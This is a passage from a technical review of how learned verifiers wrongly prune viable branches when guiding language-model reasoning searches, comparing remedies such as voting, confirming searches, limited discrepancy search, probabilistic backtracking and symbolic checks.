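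An outside verifier can still help such a model by choosing among complete answers. Gan and colleagues tested a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which solved 51.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems with one sample. Best-of-N with their verifier raised this to 63.3 per cent, but using the verifier trained only on human step labels lowered it to 46.0 per cent.

There is also some evidence that scoring partial attempts during the search helps. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search for information and answer questions. At each step, a value model scores several possible continuations, and the search follows the one with the highest score. The value model is based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking and trained on the agent's own runs. The researchers found that this small model was enough to steer the agent towards better results. They repeat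 the whole search several times and combine the answers, so one wrongly pruned branch need not make the final answer wrong.

Reasoning models thus still benefit from outside selection, and a trained agent can benefit from outside guidance. It remains unclear whether deleting branches of a long reasoning text works better than using the same number of tokens to generate additional complete answers.

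### Did earlier studies find the same compounding?

Phua and colleagues write that two earlier papers also noted that false prunes compound multiplicatively along a search. Both papers are about imperfect judgement, but neither measured this effect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a program selects or trains for a high score from a learned reward model. A larger reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" score. With best-of-n selection, the true score first rose and then fell as n increased. It followed the formula

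true score = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), beyond which further selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also describes the result as a rise followed by a decline.

All of these answers were complete, and the formula has no term for search depth. The harm came from accepting overrated answers and grew with the amount of selection, so it is closer to misleading top scores in a wide beam. Gao and colleagues also show that if the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, and the true scores were normal too, a higher learned score would always mean a higher expected true score. The decline, like the harm from extra candidates in a beam search, therefore requires a different kind of error.

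Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, came closer to measuring false prunes. They asked models to review their own finished answers and answer again, for up to two rounds, without telling the models whether the answers were right.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
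| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When GPT-3.5 changed the correctness of an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Replacing a right answer resembles wrongly pruning a correct branch. The experimenters then prevented these wrong rejections by using the known solutions to stop the reviews as soon as an answer was right. Accuracy then rose instead of falling, to 84.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 97.5 per cent for GPT-4.

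But Huang and colleagues tested two reviews of a finished answer rather than a sequence of checks along a search path, and a later review can restore an answer that an earlier one rejected. If the second review had overturned the same share of correct answers as the first, and neither had repaired any wrong ones, accuracy after both would have been 87.7 per cent for GPT-4 and 84.6 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo. It was actually 89.0 and 90.0 per cent. The results therefore show the kind of error that could compound in a search, but they don't show it compounding. They also predate current reasoning models.

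The same paper also compared debate with plain sampling on GSM8K. Three copies of a model debated their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, and reached 83.0 per cent accuracy. The most common of nine independent answers was correct 88.2 per cent of the time.

### Measuring false prunes during a search

None of these comparisons gives the false-prune rate at each depth for the states a search visits. Those rates would show whether losses build up steadily, as the constant-rate formula assumes, or happen mostly in the first few steps. Yu and colleagues came closest, because they tested whether prefixes from real searches were viable. They grouped failures by the number of viable candidates and found that the search most often lost its last viable prefix when few candidates were viable. They did not report a rate per state or break the failures down by depth.

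One likely reason is the amount of computation required. With 64 candidates at each of ten steps and 16 completions per candidate, a single problem requires 10,240 completions, and the 500 problems of MATH-500 require about 5 million. Testing a random sample of the discarded prefixes at each depth would require much less computation. For beam search, the test would also need to record whether any viable prefix remained.

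Even then, sampled completions would mislabel some viable states as dead, as they do in training labels, and pruning one of these states would be counted as correct. Such states are most common on hard problems, so the measured rate would be least reliable where a good verifier matters most.

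## Search methods that survive a wrong prune

In the formula (1 − α)ᴹ, one false prune ends a path because the search acts on a single verdict and never reverses it. A search can instead get a second verdict before discarding a state, or keep the state so that it can return to it later. Both take extra work, and pruning is worthwhile only if that work stays below the break-even limit.

### Asking the verifier several times

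Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10 per cent of viable states, and repeated calls on the same state err independently. A majority of five calls rejects a viable state only if at least three of them are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

Survival over 20 checks then rises from 12 to 84 per cent, but each state needs up to five calls. The table compares this voting rule with others for a verifier that also misses 30 per cent of dead states.

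| Rule for discarding a state | α | β | Survival over 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Majority of five calls | 0.9% | 16% | 84% |
| Both of two calls agree | 1% | 51% | 82% |
| All three calls agree | 0.1% | 66% | 98% |
| Any of five calls objects | 41% | 0.2% | 0.003% |

Requiring agreement to prune takes few extra calls, because the program can stop at the first vote to keep. With a limit of two calls, a viable state needs 1.1 on average and a dead state needs 1.7. But both unanimous rules leave more than half of the dead states unpruned, so in a binary tree the wasted work grows with depth. A majority vote lowers both error rates if each starts below 50 per cent.

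The last rule in the table is common for checking finished proofs. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if every run of the checker accepts it, so extra runs catch more errors but also reject more correct proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that majority voting hardly helped on olympiad-level proofs, while rejecting on a single objection did. Its explanation is that a single reading seldom finds the error. If each reading finds it 20 per cent of the time, a majority of five finds it 6 per cent of the time, and at least one of the five finds it 67 per cent of the time. Rejecting on a single objection makes sense when accepting a flawed proof is the main risk, but a search that applied this rule at every step would lose nearly every correct path.

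Voting also cannot correct errors that the verifier repeats on every call. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10 per cent of viable states, with 5 per cent always rejected and the other errors random. A majority vote over five calls lowers α only to 5.1 per cent, which gives 35 per cent survival over 20 checks, and no number of calls can raise survival above 36 per cent. The judges in Iyengar's data behaved more like this verifier than like independent voters. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) likewise argues that adding critics cannot remove missed errors that fall in a blind spot they all share, and that the remedy is a new source of evidence, such as a tool, a human expert or a formal check.

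### Confirming a prune with a second search

Chess programs have long used a second search to decide whether to prune a branch. In *null-move pruning*, the program lets the player whose turn it is pass, then searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the player is still so far ahead that the opponent would have avoided this position, the program abandons the branch. This assumes that the best real move is better than passing, which is false in zugzwang, where every move makes the player's position worse. The shallow search can also overlook a threat.

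In David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008), when the null-move shortcut would prune a branch, the program first searches the real moves, one move less deeply than planned. Within that search it prunes without this check, so it cuts a branch only if the shortcut has already fired at an earlier position on the same line. If the real moves are worse than passing, the program restores the full depth and searches again.

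On 353 positions with a forced mate in five moves, the program solved 340 with confirmation and 286 without. On 434 positions with a mate in four, it solved 431 with confirmation and 379 without. On three other sets of positions, confirmation made the search tree 1.6 to 2.1 times as large. The shortcut can instead be made more cautious by searching one level deeper after the pass, but in the deepest test the program then had to examine more than twice as many positions as with confirmation. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu left out positions in which either side had only a king and pawns, where zugzwang is common, so most of the improvement probably came from threats the shallow search had missed.

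The confirming search helps because it examines real moves, which the shortcut ignores. If a learned verifier had an α of 10 per cent and a confirming search repeated one in five of the verifier's false prunes, α would fall to 2 per cent and survival over 20 checks would rise to 67 per cent. A confirming search that relied on the same verifier's scores could repeat many more of the false prunes.

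The program needs to confirm only proposed discards, but a useful verifier proposes many. If half the states are viable, α is 10 per cent and β is 30 per cent, the program would have to confirm 40 per cent of the verdicts. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies this trade-off for a weak verifier backed by a strong one. A policy for combining them should keep wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and calls to the strong verifier low, but making both error rates small enough may require more calls.

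### A budget of overrides

A search can also overrule the verifier a limited number of times. This works even if the verifier's errors are permanent, because the search doesn't depend on a later check to reverse them. *Limited Discrepancy Search* (Harvey and Ginsberg, 1995) applies this idea to binary trees in which a rule of thumb determines which child to try first. The program follows the preferred child at every level. If that fails, it tries every path that departs from the rule at most once, then at most twice, and so on.

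With x overrides, a path survives if it contains no more than x false prunes. For independent errors this has probability

sum, for j = 0 to x, of C(M, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ᴹ⁻ʲ,

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j checks out of M. The next table uses an α of 5 per cent and 20 checks.

| Overrides allowed | Path survival | Most paths to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1 |
| 1 | 74% | 21 |
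| 2 | 92% | 211 |
| 3 | 98% | 1,351 |

Allowing two overrides recovers most of the lost solutions while searching a tiny fraction of the full tree's paths, which number about a million. For 90 per cent survival over 20 checks, two overrides raise the tolerable rate of wrong prunes per check, α, from 0.53 per cent to about 5.6 per cent.

However, the tolerable rate still shrinks roughly as 1/M. With an α of 1 per cent and 100 checks, two overrides again give 92 per cent survival, but the search may have to try 5,051 paths. If α stayed at 5 per cent over 100 checks, raising survival above 90 per cent would take eight overrides and about 200 billion paths. More branching also increases the number of paths. With five children per state instead of two, two overrides over 20 levels allow up to 3,121 paths.

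Harvey and Ginsberg calculated the benefit of limited discrepancy search for a tree 100 levels deep, in which a randomly chosen child of a viable state is dead 10 per cent of the time. The rule for ordering children ranks a viable child first 97.5 per cent of the time, so the first path succeeds in only about 8 per cent of cases. Limited discrepancy search has an even chance of success after about 20 paths, or 2,000 states. Choosing children at random takes about 26,000 paths to reach the same chance. Ordinary backtracking hardly improves on the first path, because it revisits the most recent choices first and so spends its time below an early mistake.

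Much of this result is due to their tree having many solutions. With only one solution path, the formula above would give 28 per cent success after searching all 101 paths with at most one override. In their tree, a viable state has 1.8 viable children on average, so an override often opens another viable branch even where the rule made no mistake.

The original algorithm repeats earlier paths each time it raises the limit. *Improved Limited Discrepancy Search* describes a version that generates each path once. This reduces the work of searching a full tree of depth 20 by a factor of about 11, but if the search stops at a limit of two overrides, it saves only 22 of 233 paths.

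Overrides save more when they are used where errors are likely. Walsh (1997) notes in *Depth-Bounded Discrepancy Search* that branching rules are more often wrong near the top of a tree, and tries departures from the rules there first. Suppose all the false prunes in the 20-check example fall on the first five checks, each with an α of 20 per cent. Allowing up to two overrides on those checks gives 94 per cent survival with at most 16 paths.

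Harvey and Ginsberg also suggest looking a few levels ahead. If the preferred child leads to a dead end within those levels, taking the other child doesn't count as an override. Looking l levels ahead multiplies the work by at most 2ˡ, while each extra override multiplies it by up to the depth of the tree. At a depth of 20, four levels of look-ahead therefore multiply the work by at most 16, and an extra override multiplies it by up to 20.

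*Limited Discrepancy Beam Search* (Furcy and Koenig, 2005) adds the same kind of backtracking to beam search. The algorithm can return to states outside the beam, so it eventually finds a solution if one exists, and it solved more large problems than ordinary beam search.

Overrides work less well when false prunes cluster on certain problems. If α is 0 on half the problems and 10 per cent on the other half, two overrides give 84 per cent survival over 20 checks, compared with 92 per cent when α is 5 per cent on every problem. Clustering helps a search without overrides, as shown earlier, but it also means that a problem with one false prune often has several, which is more than a small number of overrides can correct.

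### Going back with a probability

An override budget treats each verdict as a yes or no. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, by Dhruv Rohatgi and others, presents VGB, an algorithm that uses the size of the verifier's score to decide how often to extend a prefix and how often to backtrack. The score estimates the prefix's *value*, which for a right-or-wrong task is the chance that the language model will complete the prefix correctly. VGB aims to sample correct texts in the same proportions as the model would write them.

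The usual method chooses each next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for the step times the estimated value of the prefix it leads to. It never goes back. VGB starts from an empty text and repeats the following procedure:

1. Give each possible next step the same weight as in the usual method.
2. Give the option of erasing the latest step a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix.
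3. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise, choose among these options in proportion to their weights.

After a set number of rounds, the program returns the text if it is complete and starts again if it is not.

Suppose the current prefix has an estimated value of 0.2 and two possible next steps, each with a probability of one half under the model. Both lead to prefixes with a true value of 0.3, but the verifier scores one correctly and gives the other 0.01. VGB's weights are then 0.15 for the correctly scored step, 0.005 for the underrated one and 0.2 for going back. A search with a threshold of 0.1 would delete the underrated prefix, whereas VGB chooses it in about 1.4 per cent of moves. From there, the estimated values of the continuations average 0.3 and going back has a weight of only 0.01, so 97 per cent of moves go forward. The low score reduces the weight for entering the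 prefix and the weight for going back from it by the same factor, so the two effects balance.

Rohatgi and colleagues use a simple example to show how small errors in value accumulate without this balance. A model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the usual method still produces only correct strings, but at each position it chooses *a* 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. Over 100 letters, the expected number of *a*'s is about half a standard deviation too high. Over 10,000 letters, it is nearly five standard deviations too high, so the method almost never produces a typical correct string.

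This error grows in proportion to ε√H, where H is the number of steps. Unlike compounding false prunes, it doesn't make any solution unreachable, but it shifts the search towards the kind of solution that the verifier overrates.

In another of the paper's examples, the verifier's score arrives one step late. It can't help choose the newest step, so the usual method does no better than the unguided model. VGB can still use the score, because it shows whether the previous step was a mistake that should be erased.

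The main theorem assumes that every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that the program can check finished texts exactly. The distribution of completed texts can then be made as close to the correct one as desired. One run takes a number of rounds proportional to H² × (1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, and may have to be repeated about H times before it ends on a complete text. Errors in the estimates therefore slow the search instead of accumulating along the text, but the slowdown can be large. For example, an estimate of 0.01 for a true value of 0.3 makes 1 + ε equal to 30, which multiplies the theorem's bound on the rounds by 810,000.

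The assumption also rules out the worst kind of false prune, in which the verifier gives a viable prefix a value of exactly zero. VGB would never enter that prefix, and no finite ε would cover the error. A further theorem requires only that the errors be small on average over correct texts, but a zero for any prefix of a correct text breaks that condition too. This theorem also gives a weaker guarantee. For 20 steps and 1 + ε = 2, it guarantees that 90 per cent of correct texts, weighted by how often they should appear, are at most 38,400 times rarer than they should be.

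VGB's advantage over the usual method on the three-letter task grew with the length of the string. In another task, a small transformer had to complete sequences of balanced brackets that began in a way rare in its training data. With a similar number of calls to the model, neither of two rival methods, at any setting tested, beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB brought the distribution of lengths closer to the correct one, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but did not improve the mix of data types. VGB generally needed more computation. None of these tasks involved long mathematical reasoning, so we can't tell from them how VGB would perform with a PRM.

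### Backtracking with a limit on width

Soft ordering keeps every state available, but the search can get stuck among short prefixes, as greedy best-first search did in the comparison by Cinquin and colleagues. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *width-limited tree search*, which stores at most W prefixes at each depth. The search repeatedly picks a stored prefix, has the language model write one more step, scores the result and updates the average score of every earlier prefix on the path. It favours prefixes with high averages and those it has seldom tried.

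The search can expand a prefix only if it lies at the deepest full level or deeper. If W is 8 and the search has stored eight prefixes at level 5, it can return to any of those eight but can no longer branch from levels 1 to 4. A low score therefore postpones a prefix, and the search loses it for good only when a deeper level fills up. If all eight stored prefixes are dead, the search is stuck below them, as a beam search would be. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that poor prefixes may take up the limited space before the search can recognise them.

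In return, the tree cannot grow exponentially. With D levels and N finished solutions, the search generates at most W × D + N prefixes. For the main settings with the Qwen3 models on mathematics, this limit is 8 × 16 + 16 = 144 prefixes.

Whenever the search finishes a solution, an optional rule reopens closed levels by deleting the stored prefixes that begin the same way as that solution. This makes room for different approaches, which is also the purpose of the diversity-preserving selection described for beam search. Another optional rule stops the search when two finished solutions agree.

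The table gives averages over four benchmarks for each model. Llama-3.1-8B worked with a PRM, and Qwen3-14B judged its own steps.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Llama time per problem | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 54.3% | 15,100 | 1.2 s | 38.8% | 36,400 |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 10,400 | 2.7 s | 40.7% | 47,900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% | 65,100 | 15.6 s | 41.2% | 115,400 |
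| Width-limited tree search | 62.4% | 21,300 | 8.3 s | 45.7% | 29,700 |

The new method was the most accurate with both models, but with Llama it was seven times slower than best-of-16, because most steps can't start until earlier ones finish. The token counts also leave out the verifier's own text, which matters for Qwen because it reasoned at length before each verdict.

Backtracking alone accounts for little of the improvement with Qwen. Without the two optional rules, width-limited search scored 41.7 per cent with 20,900 tokens, and a narrower beam search scored 41.3 per cent with 20,800. Adding only the deletion rule raised accuracy to 44.9 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the core structure, but these figures suggest that reopening the tree to different approaches matters more.

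They also counted recoveries on two AIME competitions. Of 111 successful runs, 110 returned to an earlier prefix at least once. In 19 of them, the search reached a wrong final answer, then went back and found the right one. Even those 19 do not prove that backtracking was necessary, because independent sampling can also produce a right answer after a wrong one.

The choice of verifier affected accuracy more than the choice of search method. When Llama judged its own steps instead of using the PRM, the accuracy of width-limited search fell from 62.4 to 45.1 per cent, still above beam search at 42.5 per cent.

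### Weighing all the advice

*Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh, 2016) proves that a search for a single target can tolerate a fixed error rate at any depth if it can recover from bad advice. Each node in the tree points to a neighbour. A node is faulty with probability q, in which case the neighbour it points to is chosen at random and stays the same throughout the search.

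Permanent faults make search much slower even when the tree is just a hub with n leaves, one of which holds the target. A few queries to the hub would reveal the target if each query got a fresh answer, but if the hub's one answer is permanently wrong, the program has to try about half of the leaves.

In a deep tree, the program can instead combine pointers from many nodes. To compare two leaves, it counts how many pointers along the path between them favour each one. A wrong leaf that is far from the target can win only if nearly all of the 2D or so nodes on that path are faulty, where D is the depth of the tree. This has a probability of roughly q²ᴰ. There are about Δᴰ such leaves if each node has Δ neighbours, so the expected number that beat the target is roughly

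(Δ × q²)ᴰ.

The expected number of misleading leaves per search shrinks with depth if the fault rate q is below 1/√Δ, where Δ is the number of neighbours per node, and grows exponentially if q is above it. With 100 neighbours per node, the threshold is about 10 per cent. At a depth of 10, a fault rate of 5 per cent gives about one misleading leaf in a million searches, while 20 per cent gives about a million in every search.

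The program can benefit without reading the whole tree. Boczkowski and colleagues give an algorithm that walks from node to node and finds a target at depth d in a number of moves proportional to d√Δ. Their proof covers fault rates up to about 5 per cent with 100 neighbours per node and nearly 8 per cent with three, as in a binary tree. At a fault rate of 5 per cent, a program that followed every pointer without turning back would reach a target at depth 20 only about 36 per cent of the time.

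A program that keeps exploring after a wrong turn collects evidence of the mistake, because most nodes beyond it point back towards the target. A search with hard pruning never looks below a discarded state, so it cannot detect that the continuations would have scored well. To weigh this evidence, a search must spend some effort on states that look bad.

The theorem assumes that faults are independent and point in random directions. Boczkowski and colleagues also consider faults that occur at random but point in directions an adversary chose in advance. The threshold then falls to about 1/Δ, or around 1 per cent with 100 neighbours. The simple rule of following each pointer with a fixed probability, and otherwise moving at random, works below that threshold. Learned verifiers probably fall between these cases, since their errors tend to favour particular wrong ideas.

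### Later checks and exact checks

Waiting until the verifier has more text to score can also reduce false prunes. Cheshmi and colleagues tested the opposite change, scoring each step before the model had finished writing it. They did this to save computation, but their results also show how much checking early reduces accuracy. The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with Math-Shepherd as the PRM. Each cell shows accuracy with 4 candidates, then with 64.

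| When the PRM scores a step | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| After 32 tokens | 39.6%, 47.2% | 45.9%, 55.6% |
| After 64 tokens | 42.0%, 51.2% | 53.9%, 59.3% |
| After 128 tokens | 45.5%, 51.3% | 55.2%, 66.1% |
| After the whole step | 46.2%, 51.4% | 51.7%, 58.8% |

In all four comparisons, accuracy rose as the check moved from 32 to 128 tokens. Llama was never more accurate with early rejection than with whole steps, although the paper's abstract reports compute savings of 1.4 to 9 times with no loss. Qwen was more accurate when candidates were rejected after 64 or 128 tokens. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that Qwen writes more exploratory steps, so rejecting weak ones early makes room for better candidates. In their other tests, later checks did not always raise accuracy. With a smaller PRM on the SAT-MATH benchmark, Llama's accuracy with 64 candidates fell from 44.6 per cent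 at 64 tokens to 39.5 per cent at 128.

Cheshmi and colleagues justify early checks with a model in which each token adds an independent random amount to the score. The correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is then √(τ/L), so a correlation of 0.8 requires 64 per cent of the step. The measured correlation was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. But both this correlation and their guarantee concern the PRM's later score, not viability. The guarantee also assumes that candidates with better early scores will on average finish with better scores. They warn that this may fail when the value of a step becomes clear only later, for example in programming with backtracking.

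A safer approach is to discard a state only when a program can prove it wrong, as the bounded symbolic check did in the 3-SAT experiments. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for calculations in mathematics and science. The language model writes each step in a fixed format that names an operation, its inputs, the result and the units. A program repeats the calculation and discards the step if the result or the units are wrong. A PRM then ranks the remaining steps.

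For a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, the filter would discard a step that gives the kinetic energy as 18 joules, because the correct value is 9. It would keep a step that correctly calculates the momentum as 6 kg·m/s, even though the question was about energy. The PRM, which Zi and colleagues trained on errors of this kind, has to detect that this step is irrelevant.

The PRM passed 80.2 per cent of the correct OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench without the filter and 84.5 per cent with it. By the conversion used earlier, the implied false-prune rate falls from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent per step, and survival over 20 checks rises from 60 to 68 per cent. The share of first errors located also rose, from 51.3 to 58.2 per cent. In a beam search that kept eight prefixes, the filter reduced PRM calls by 28 per cent, and accuracy on MATH was 82.6 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for an ordinary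 PRM.

The filter may still prune some branches wrongly, because the model might have corrected the error later. The filter also requires results to match to within one part in 100,000, so it would reject a step that rounds 1/3 to 0.33, even if the rounding did not affect the final answer. Another model extracts the given quantities from the question and gets them all right in 95.2 per cent of cases. If it misreads one, the filter could reject correct calculations in every candidate solution.

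The filter also cannot check many steps. Its operations cover 94.2 per cent of the steps in the benchmark solutions, but it returned no verdict on 26.1 per cent of operations in AIME 2024 and 38.5 per cent in geometry. Without a verdict, the search keeps the step and relies on the PRM alone. The accuracy gain over an ordinary PRM was 4.5 percentage points in algebra and calculus, where the filter almost always returned a verdict, and 3.2 points in geometry. If the model repeatedly fails to write a valid solution in the required format, the program accepts an answer in ordinary prose and tries to translate it. If the translation also fails, the program keeps the answer but uses it only if no verified solution exists.
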